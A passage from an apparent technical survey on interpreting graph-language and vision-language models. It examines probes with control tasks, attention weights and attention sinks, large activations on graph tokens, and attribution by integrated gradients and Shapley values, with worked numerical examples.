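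Deleting the graph token shifts all the attention to the text token, which raises the score for a machine-learning paper from 0.05 to 1. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence rises from 51% to 73%. The graph token's presence therefore affects the output even though its information about the paper does not, so an investigator who only deletes tokens could wrongly conclude that the model uses that information.

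### What a probe can establish

A linear probe for the 40 subject areas computes

p(subject | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the vector under study. Training sets A and b on papers with known subjects, and accuracy on other papers measures how much the probe can recover. Such probes can be surprisingly strong, and some match a full graph-language model on the same task.

The difficulty is that the probe itself learns. If a vector preserves everything about its input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any property of that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability separately. Their probes had to name the part of speech of each word from vectors made by ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "network" might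 count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

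All three probes name the part of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the vectors. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a result. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

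*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% at predicting randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The objection is sound because a random label still depends on the word's identity, which the vectors contain, so the control reflects both the probe's capacity and the contents of the vectors. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same vectors than as an absolute measure.

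The control also needs adapting for graphs, because papers don't recur as words do. If every paper got its own random subject, no probe could predict the subjects of new papers, and control accuracy would always be at chance. An investigator could instead divide the citation graph into 1,000 tight clusters and give each cluster a random subject. A high score on held-out papers would show that the probe can recognise a cluster and look up its label, which it could also do with the real subjects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for hidden states from a model's written reasoning. Its probes could exploit a state's position in the text, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control. The same shuffle would suit LLaGA, whose template gives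 each position a fixed role.

Even when a probe has high selectivity, the vector may encode something correlated with the property rather than the property itself. For example, a probe for a paper's year could succeed because the embedding reflects a method that became popular in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the vector genuinely encodes the property, which is a little too strong.

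The probe's position also matters. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes on vision-language models can overstate how much the model relies on the image unless the investigator also removes the image. In the HarDNN prompt, a probe on the last hidden state could recover the topic from the abstract alone. A probe on a graph token before the abstract avoids this problem, because a token's hidden state can't depend on later tokens.

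### Vision-language models that do worse than their encoders

The clearest evidence of information that is present but unused comes from images. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with the image encoders inside them. Their main models paired each of four encoders with the language model Vicuna, and training had changed only the projector. They chose six tasks that require looking at a picture rather than knowing facts. In one, a dot marks a point in one picture, such as an animal's left leg, and the model has to say which of four lettered dots marks the matching point in a second picture.

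To read the answer directly from the encoder, they took the embedding of the patch at each dot and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference. This requires no training, so the probe can't have learned the task. Only depth estimation, where the question is which of two objects is closer, needed a trained component. They also ran each full model with a blank image. These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text:

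| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Depth | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

When matching points in the same scene, the full model did worse with the image than without it. The models also chose each answer letter about as often with a blank image as with a real one, which suggests that biases in the language model determined many of the answers.

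Fu and colleagues then traced the information through the model. The cosine method still worked on hidden states in the projector and in most of the language model's layers, although for some tasks it failed in the last layer. Adding as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector did. It also corrected the bias towards certain letters. In the task of matching parts of objects, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 before fine-tuning, 0.39 after fine-tuning the projector and 0.08 after fine-tuning the language model.

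The comparison somewhat favors the cosine method, which starts with the locations of the dots, whereas the full language model has to find the dots, read their letters and then compare the patches. Those extra steps may explain part of the gap. Fu and colleagues' attention maps fit this explanation, since the language model attended more to the marked points after fine-tuning. But the information was still present without reaching the answer, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer.

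Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the encoder, the projector and the language model's output. Comparing these probes can show the stage at which information becomes hard to recover. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply, so a probe's result can depend heavily on the layer.

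*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both. If graph-language models behave similarly, they might use an embedding's information about a paper's topic, which has a name, but not its information about the shape of the surrounding citations. Language models do sometimes use what an encoder supplies. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when image vectors were restricted in how far they could draw on one another, the language model could largely make up for the lost context.

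### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to measure use more directly than a probe does, because they are part of the computation that produces the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them on recurrent networks that read a text word by word, keep a hidden state for each word, and predict from an attention-weighted average of these states.

Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention with two other measures of its importance, the gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in the word) and the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball. With a simpler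 encoder that processes each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the lower agreement, because its hidden state at one word can contain information from all the others.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but different weights that emphasized "was" gave almost the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts, but not for the hospital notes of patients whom a model identified as diabetic. In those notes, a few words probably decide the answer.

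Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients and deletions but dispute the experiment with altered weights. If three hidden states contribute 1, 0.5 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 0.5. Film reviews average 179 tokens and there is only one number to match, so it is not surprising that a search finds alternative weights. No trained model produced those weights, and another possible explanation doesn't make the original one wrong.

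"Attention is not not Explanation" describes a test in which models were trained with equal attention to every word. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on a task about hockey and baseball, so that task can't show much about attention either way. On a task about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test imposed the attention weights from a trained recurrent network on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes, the simple network scored 0.753 with the imposed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words, although on a task about anaemia those weights worked as well as the originals.

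Attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for a task. But they show whether a prediction depended on a particular input only if they agree with the effect of changing that input, and both sides accept that in these models they agreed only weakly. The problem is probably no smaller in a language model with dozens of layers, because once the layers have mixed the graph tokens, attention to one cited paper's position is no longer attention to that paper alone. The same caution applies to the finding in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* that graph tokens receive attention in all layers.

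In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used attention to find the relevant region of a picture, then masked the input to highlight that region. This improved accuracy in four families of vision-language models without further training, which is evidence that the models had located useful information without fully using it.

### Attention sinks

The weights in an attention step have to add up to one, so the model can't attend to nothing. But it can put the excess weight on a token whose value has little effect, as in the invented model at the start of this section. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

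*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) deliberately created an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. It trained two language models of 160 million parameters each, adding the same extra token to every training example for one of them. That model consistently concentrated its attention on the extra token across layers and heads (the attention computations that run side by side in a layer). The ordinary model needed several of its initial tokens for the same purpose. Because the extra token was identical in every example, the attention it received couldn't reflect anything about a particular text. A graph token at the start of a prompt might also act as a sink, regardless of the information it carries.

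### Large activations on padding

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, looked for similar behaviour in LLaGA and TEA-GLM. They define a graph sink token by the size of its hidden state x along a small set D of coordinates where very large values tend to appear:

max over d in D of |RMSNorm(x)_d| ≥ 15

Apart from the layer's trained scaling, the threshold is about 15 times the typical size of a coordinate. The definition doesn't refer to attention.

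The large values appeared in both systems on the citation graphs Cora, Arxiv and PubMed, mostly in coordinate 1512. Earlier work on Llama 2 had found such values in other coordinates, including 2533. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that processing graph tokens creates new sink coordinates. But both systems use versions of Vicuna, which derives from Llama 2, so the difference could also come from Vicuna itself. Measuring ordinary text tokens in the same model would help show which explanation is right.

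In LLaGA, the two strongest sinks, meaning the tokens with the largest activations, were always padding. The first token, which represents the paper in question, was never a sink. Attention to the two strongest sinks fell as real papers filled more of the template. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were mostly the first two of the five graph tokens, but the last three often received more attention. Tokens with large activations therefore did not always receive the most attention, and neither measure identified the tokens one would expect to matter most.

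Zhang and colleagues then changed the input. They deleted the two strongest sinks, deleted two random graph tokens that weren't sinks, or made two sinks trade places with two other tokens. These are the accuracies for naming a paper's topic:

| System and dataset | Unchanged | Without top two sinks | Without two random others | Places exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
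| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% | 56.4% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

For LLaGA, deleting the most active tokens changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while deleting other tokens at random lowered it by 2.6 to 7.9 points. TEA-GLM showed a similar contrast only on Arxiv, the graph on which Zhang and colleagues had trained it. On Cora its accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. On PubMed no deletion made much difference, but the model may still use the graph tokens there, because the three remaining tokens may carry the same information as the two deleted ones. Deleting all five would be a better test.

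The contrast was weaker for link prediction. With TEA-GLM on PubMed, deleting the sink tokens lowered the score from 62.3% to 60.7%, while deleting random other tokens lowered it slightly less, to 61.4%. On Cora, deleting the sink tokens lowered the score by 3.3 points, so these tokens sometimes matter.

When Zhang and colleagues deleted every sink, new ones appeared across the sequence in LLaGA, but in TEA-GLM the remaining tokens rarely crossed the threshold. This suggests that, at least in LLaGA, large activations aren't tied to particular tokens.

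They also applied the logit lens to TEA-GLM. From about layer 20, the sink positions frequently decoded to "paper" on all three datasets, though with low probability. Many other readings were punctuation or word fragments. This fits the idea that the sinks contain only general information about the kind of data. It is weaker evidence than the deletions, because the logit lens can miss content that other methods find.

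### Whether shifted positions explain the losses

LLaGA's template gives each position a meaning, so deleting a token might do harm by shifting the tokens after it. In a sequence numbered from 0 to 110, deleting positions 5 and 6 moves the 104 tokens that follow forward by two places, while deleting positions 40 and 80 moves 39 tokens by one place and 30 by two. Sinks tend to be near the front, so deleting them should usually shift more of the sequence than deleting random other tokens, yet deleting the sinks did almost no harm.

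Rearranging the tokens did little harm either. Moving every sink to the front left accuracy on Cora at 88.2%, and the largest loss in any rearrangement test was 1.8 points, for links on PubMed. A moved token also keeps its description of the paper's place in the tree. Shifted positions are therefore unlikely to explain the 7.9 points lost on Cora.

The loss is still puzzling, because removing two random neighbours from more than 100 tokens shouldn't matter so much. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaGA without any neighbours, its accuracy on arXiv papers was only two points lower. The random deletions may have caused the loss by sometimes removing the central paper, which is never a sink. Zhang and colleagues don't say that they protected it. Exchanging places would leave the central paper in the prompt, which would explain why the exchange did so little damage.

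Removing the central paper could account for the whole loss on Cora only if the deletions removed it in at least 9% of cases. For that to happen, the deleted tokens would have to be drawn from a pool of no more than about 22, instead of the 109 that remain after setting aside two sinks. The pool could be that small for papers with few neighbours if most of their padding counted as sinks. Repeating the experiment with the central paper protected, and separately with only neighbours or only padding deleted, would show whether its removal explains the loss. Replacing tokens instead of deleting them would also keep the length constant, though the choice of replacement introduces other problems.

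The main negative result doesn't depend on this explanation. Removing the most active tokens with almost no loss in a single system is enough to refute the assumption that large activations identify the tokens a prediction depends on. Two systems are too few to establish how often the assumption fails, especially when both use Vicuna and all the data are citation graphs. Zhang and colleagues also found large activations near the start of the graph tokens in InstructGLM, using a lower threshold of 10, but they didn't test the effect of removing those tokens.

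## Attribution by gradients and Shapley values

Attribution methods divide one prediction among the parts of the input, so they seem like a direct way to measure how much an embedding contributed. For HarDNN, the output F could be the log-probability of the answer "machine learning", or the amount by which it exceeds the log-probability of "cryptography and security". The method gives a credit to every coordinate, soft token or word. With integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of the most common methods, the credits add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a *reference input*. The investigator has to choose the reference, and for an embedding there is no obviously right choice.

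### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Multiplying it by that number gives a simple credit:

cᵢ = zᵢ · ∂F/∂zᵢ

If the output F is a weighted sum of the coordinates, gradient times input credits each coordinate with its weight times its value, and the credits add up to F. For other functions, they usually don't. For example, F = z₁z₂ has gradient (3, 2) at (2, 3), so each coordinate gets a credit of 6 and the credits add up to 12, although F is 6.

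Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a worse problem with the function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though F would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen when a language model already gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Small changes to the embedding barely change that probability, so an embedding that determined the answer may get almost no credit.

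### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by averaging gradients along a straight line from a reference r to the actual input z:

cᵢ = (zᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂zᵢ at the point r + α(z − r) dα

They call the method *integrated gradients*. Its main attraction is a property known as completeness:

Σᵢ cᵢ = F(z) − F(r)

For F = z₁z₂ at (2, 3) again, with (0, 0) as the reference, the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for z₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and z₁ changes by 2, so its credit is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for z₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and z₂ changes by 3, so its credit is 1 × 3 = 3.

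With (1, 0) as the reference, the points on the path are (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for z₁ still averages 1.5, but z₁ now moves by only 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The gradient for z₂ averages 1.5 over a distance of 3, so its attribution is 4.5.

| Reference | Output there | Credit of z₁ | Credit of z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

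Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the model's output is close to zero. All three references in the table meet this criterion, but the credit assigned to z₁ still ranges from zero to half the total, depending on the reference.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if the error is too large.

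Much of the case for the method is that it satisfies certain axioms. Two networks that compute the same function get the same credits, and an input that never affects the output gets none. The straight line is also the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that proofs based on such axioms take the class of methods and the path as given, so they don't show that the method is free of assumptions. The proofs also don't determine which reference to use.

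Another axiom requires credits to stay the same when an input's units change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, so stretching or shifting individual coordinates does not change their credits, but rotating the embedding does. The sum of the credits over all the coordinates in an embedding stays the same under rotation, because it is a dot product between the gradient and the change in the vector.

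### A vector has no agreed blank

For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the reference, which is a valid but empty picture. For text, they use an embedding of zeros. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero represents a word with no importance. This argument applies to word embeddings learned along with the model's other weights. There is no particular reason to expect a projector trained against a frozen language model to give uninformative papers soft tokens with small norms, and G-Retriever's tokens have a very large component that is the same for every graph.

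Even a zero baseline is ambiguous. If the projector computes t = Wz + b, a node embedding of zeros produces the soft token b, not a soft token of zeros.

Suppose F is HarDNN's score for machine learning minus its score for security, and that it equals 4 with the paper's own five soft tokens. An investigator leaves the abstract alone and tries several references for the tokens. The numbers are invented:

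| Reference for the five tokens | F with the reference | Credit of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 | 3 |
| Average tokens over many papers | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens of another machine-learning paper | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Tokens of a security paper | −1 | 5 |

All four credits are correct. The first includes any effect the tokens have as a fixed prompt, while the second mostly leaves that out. The third is tiny because both papers have the same topic, so it doesn't show that the model ignores the embedding's topic. An explanation such as "the embedding contributed 3" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

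LLaGA's padding tokens are another possible baseline, since the model received them in training. But padding only stands for missing neighbours. The first position always holds the paper in question, so padding there would be as unfamiliar to the model as zeros might be.

Only the soft tokens change in the table, so by completeness their total attribution equals the difference between two outputs. Computing this difference takes two runs of the model and no gradients, so integrated gradients is unnecessary for it. The integration path matters only for dividing the difference further, among the five tokens or between the tokens and the text.

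Points on the path may not represent anything. GraphSAGE, for instance, rescales its embeddings to length one. The midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the encoder could never produce it. The language model's gradient at that point still affects the credits. ELM gave fairly consistent descriptions of midpoints between films, so intermediate points can be meaningful, but this may not be true of a new encoder.

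Starting from zero causes another difficulty in models that use RMSNorm. Every point on the line from zero to t has the same direction, and RMSNorm removes the differences in size, so the first layer receives practically the same vector all along the line. The points differ in direction only after the layer adds its output to them. Suppose t is (50, 0) and the first layer adds (0, 1). The sum points 90 degrees away from the first axis at the start of the path, 11 degrees a tenth of the way along, and 1 degree at the end. Nearly nine-tenths of the turn happens in the first tenth of the path, which contains only two of the points when the sum uses 20 evenly spaced ones. G-Retriever's long tokens might well behave like this, so checking the total is important.

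Averaging over many references, such as the embeddings of 1,000 other papers, makes the credits depend less on any single one. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the credits then add up to F(z) minus the average output over the references. Using the average embedding as the only reference can give a different total. For F = z₁z₂ and the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The references (0, 0) and (2, 4) have outputs of 0 and 8, which average 4, so the credits add up to 2. The average embedding is (1, 2) and its output is 2, so with that reference the credits add up to 4. Averaging over real papers keeps the end points realistic, but the investigator still has to decide which papers to include.

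### Shapley values

Shapley values treat the parts of the input as players who share a payout. Let v(S) be the output when the parts in S keep their actual values and all others take their reference values. With n parts, the credit of part j is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the average amount by which j changes the output when the parts arrive one at a time in random order.

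For F = z₁z₂ at (2, 3) with the reference (1, 0), the outputs are F(1, 0) = 0, F(2, 0) = 0, F(1, 3) = 3 and F(2, 3) = 6. Changing z₁ from its reference value to its actual value adds 0 if z₁ is changed first and 3 if it is changed second, so its credit is the average, 1.5. For z₂ the two amounts are 3 and 6, so its credit is 4.5. Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have been changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

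Shapley values don't require gradients, so words can be either present or absent. But they do require the model's outputs for partial prompts, such as HarDNN's soft tokens with every third word of its abstract, which may be unlike anything in the training data. A prompt with 300 words and five soft tokens has 2³⁰⁵ possible combinations, so software has to sample them. Treating the soft tokens as one part and the abstract as another reduces the number to four.

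### One vector against hundreds of words

Comparing an embedding with the text requires adding up the credits on each side, which can be done in several ways. In an invented prompt with one graph token and three words, the score rises by 4 only if all four are present. The first word also adds 3 and the second subtracts 3, whatever else is there. The Shapley values divide the joint gain of 4 equally, so the graph token gets 1 and the words get 4, −2 and 1.

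| Method | Graph token | Text | Graph token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 | 25% |
| Absolute sum | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 12.5% |
| Shapley values for two blocks | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The two words' opposing attributions cancel in the signed sum, but both add to the absolute sum. The two-block calculation splits the attribution evenly because neither the graph token nor the text adds anything alone.

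The credits from the first two methods also depend on how many pieces the input is divided into. If the joint gain required 300 words instead of three, the graph token's credit would fall from 1 to 0.013. If the projector produced five soft tokens and the gain required all of them along with the three words, the embedding would get five-eighths of the gain. The two-block split would stay at 50% in both cases. Someone who wants to measure the contribution of the embedding as a whole should therefore define the blocks first and calculate one credit for each.

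Absolute sums have two more drawbacks. First, they don't always add up to the difference in output. For example, credits of 3 and −1 explain a difference of 2, but their absolute values sum to 4. Sahoo and Mishra's GRAFT equates the sum of average absolute credits with the average difference in output, which is true only if no credit is negative. Second, absolute sums accumulate sampling error. If the estimates for 300 irrelevant words are off by 0.01 on average, they add 3 to the total, and a graph token with a credit of 1 that accounts for the entire difference would get a share of only 25%.

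### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use absolute sums to measure how much models that compare pictures with text rely on each. They calculate Shapley values for all the words and image patches together and define

text share = Σ|φ| over words / (Σ|φ| over words + Σ|φ| over patches)

To remove a word they replace it with a special mask token, and to remove a patch they set its pixels to zero. They choose the size of the patches so that a picture has roughly as many as the sentence has tokens, usually 16. For p tokens they sample 2p + 1 combinations. (Their printed Shapley formula lacks a factor of 1/n, which doesn't affect the shares.)

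They tested three kinds of model, LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF, on judging whether a caption fits a picture. These are the text shares for correct captions from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions, and from VALSE, a test whose false captions differ from the true ones in a word or phrase:

| Model | MSCOCO | VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned to find pictures | 63.4% | 60.9% |
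| ALBEF, fine-tuned to answer questions | 64.1% | 62.4% |

Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models depend more on words or on pictures. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the balance varies from model to model, which seems right as far as the rankings go.

The measure is designed to be independent of accuracy, for good reason. Suppose a model correctly reports that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If the investigator removes the picture, the model will probably still report a mismatch. Accuracy doesn't change, so an investigator relying on it would wrongly conclude that the model never used the picture. Measuring the change in accuracy also misses cases in which the model used the picture but misread it.

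But this independence also has a drawback. A share doesn't measure how much the output changes, so a model whose output barely moves gets percentages as definite as any other. On MSCOCO, the version of ALBEF fine-tuned for questions accepted almost every caption, true or false, and its text share for false captions was still 62.8%. In VALSE's counting test, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the false captions used small numbers, which are common in training, but its text share stayed at about 47%. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as a strength, but it also means that the share can't distinguish a model that counts the objects from one that prefers familiar numbers.

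For graph-language models, the main obstacle is the number of tokens. An investigator can cut a picture into more or fewer patches to match the length of a sentence, but can't divide a single soft token to match a 300-word abstract. Parcalabescu and Frank tested encoders and left models that generate text to future work. Those models also usually lack a mask token, so the text, like the embedding, would need a reference, and the embedding's share would depend on both references.

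### Explaining each input separately

Many researchers explain each type of input separately, for example with a heat map for an X-ray and highlighted words for the accompanying report. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that this is systematically misleading. In its example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia, the heat map marks the lungs and the highlights mark relevant words, so a doctor would assume that the model combined the X-ray and the report, when it had ignored the X-ray and responded to the phrase "common cold".

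The objection is convincing when the two maps have separate scales. If the largest value in each map is rescaled to 1, an image whose credits are all below 0.001 looks as important as the text. The objection is weaker against Shapley values computed over the whole input, because they put every part on one scale and give zero credit to a part that never changes the output.

Agarwal's point about interactions does apply to them. The product z₁z₂ and the sum 1.5z₁ + z₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3), and with a reference of (0, 0), each input gets a credit of 3 in both cases. Yet setting z₁ to zero reduces the product to 0 and the sum only to 3. So the credits alone can't show whether the model needed the embedding and the text together.

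Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of models with several types of input. Explanations should remain stable under changes that don't matter. The parts they highlight should be enough to preserve the output, and removing those parts should change it. His remaining requirement compares two effects of replacing one type of input with a neutral reference. If the output changes by Δf and the explanation for that input changes by ΔE, then

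ΔE ≥ a·Δf − b

for some constants a > 0 and b ≥ 0. He intends this to catch explanations that overstate an input's role as well as those that understate it, but the formula does only the second. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δf is zero, and any value of ΔE satisfies the inequality, including a large one. Catching the pneumonia model would take an upper limit on ΔE too. The "neutral reference", for which he suggests a tensor of zeros, also brings back the problem of choosing a blank.

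Agarwal's evidence from graphs is a single example. He trained a graph-language model on Cora and applied the logit lens to one paper whose correct label was "theory". The words decoded at the graph tokens stayed the same through the layers, while those at the text tokens changed. This is a reason to distrust the logit lens on graph tokens, but it has little bearing on gradients or Shapley values. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, is less critical than Agarwal. It concludes that existing explanation tools need considerable refinement before they work well for models with several types of input.

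### What credits can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often read a positive credit as a sign that increasing a feature would raise the output, and a credit of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe. Their theorem has four premises:

1. *The method is complete and linear.* Complete means that the credits add up to the output minus the average output over the references. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, satisfy both conditions. Plain gradients don't have to.
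2. *The feature can vary continuously, and some of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood of interest.* If coordinate 71 is 0.4 and the question concerns values from 0.3 to 0.5, a reference of zero qualifies.
3. *The class of possible models is rich.* It has to include models that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but linear models don't.
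4. *The investigator sees only the credits, and the inference has to work for every model in the class.*

Under these conditions, no rule based on the credits can distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the input better than guessing. If a rule correctly identifies one kind at least 70% of the time, then for some model it also misclassifies the other kind as the first at least 70% of the time.

A feature's credit relative to a reference does not determine how the output changes near the feature's current value, as an example with one feature shows. Let x = 2, let the reference be 0, and consider three functions. The first is x/2, the second is x up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the third is x up to 1.5 and then 3 − x. All three go from 0 at the reference to 1 at x = 2, so x gets a credit of 1 in each case. But near x = 2 the first is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. Functions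 that are identical near x = 2 can also give x different credits. A function that equals 1 everywhere matches the second function near x = 2 but gives x a credit of 0.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP had accuracy close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of these networks was a language model, so the failure rate for soft tokens is unknown.

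The theorem rules out inferring from an embedding's credit of 3 how the answer would change if the embedding were slightly different. The credits still add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output, and the proof gives no reason against using them to study that difference. The theorem also doesn't address whether a word that can only be present or absent made a difference, since such a word can't be varied slightly.

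Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing that question directly by running the model. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, enough trials will detect any effect above a given size. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with more than 90% reliability, whether ten features together can change the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so searching all 768 coordinates of a node embedding is infeasible. A narrower question takes far fewer runs. For example, to find out whether moving HarDNN's embedding towards the security papers would lower its score for machine learning, an investigator can run the model at 20 points along the direction between the two groups' averages.

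### Random weights and planted signals

A good attribution has to reflect what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of this, replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and recalculating the attribution. If the attribution looks the same, it can't have depended on anything the model learned.

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the embedding (1, 1), with trained weights (2, 0). Gradient times input gives the credits (2, 0). Replacing the trained weights with the random weights (−1, 3) changes the credits to (−1, 3), so the method passes the randomisation test. A method that reported only the size of each coordinate would give (1, 1) both times and fail. In a graph-language model, an investigator can randomise the projector and the language model separately to test whether the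 credits depend on the training of each.

The test can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with training, but it can't show that any credit is correct. A method that calculated the right credits and then assigned them to the wrong tokens would still pass, because its results would change when the weights changed.

To check an attribution method, an investigator needs a case in which the right answer is known. One can be made by planting a signal, as Sahoo and Mishra did when they added an artificial feature to their graphs and looked for it in GRAFT's rankings. They calculated the rankings using integrated gradients with a reference of zero. That reference is easier to defend for their data than for embeddings, because a zero in their data usually means that a word is absent.

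Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted several kinds of signal in artificial networks and compared four methods. When a single node determined the label, the plain gradient ranked that node first every time, GNNExplainer did so 90% of the time, and integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, 70% of the time. The order changed when the signal involved several nodes. These are the average shares of absolute credit that went to the right nodes:

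| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central node and its neighbours | 93% | 92% | 77% | 68% |
| A connected group | 72% | 72% | 46% | 50% |
| A branching cascade | 78% | 77% | 50% | 49% |

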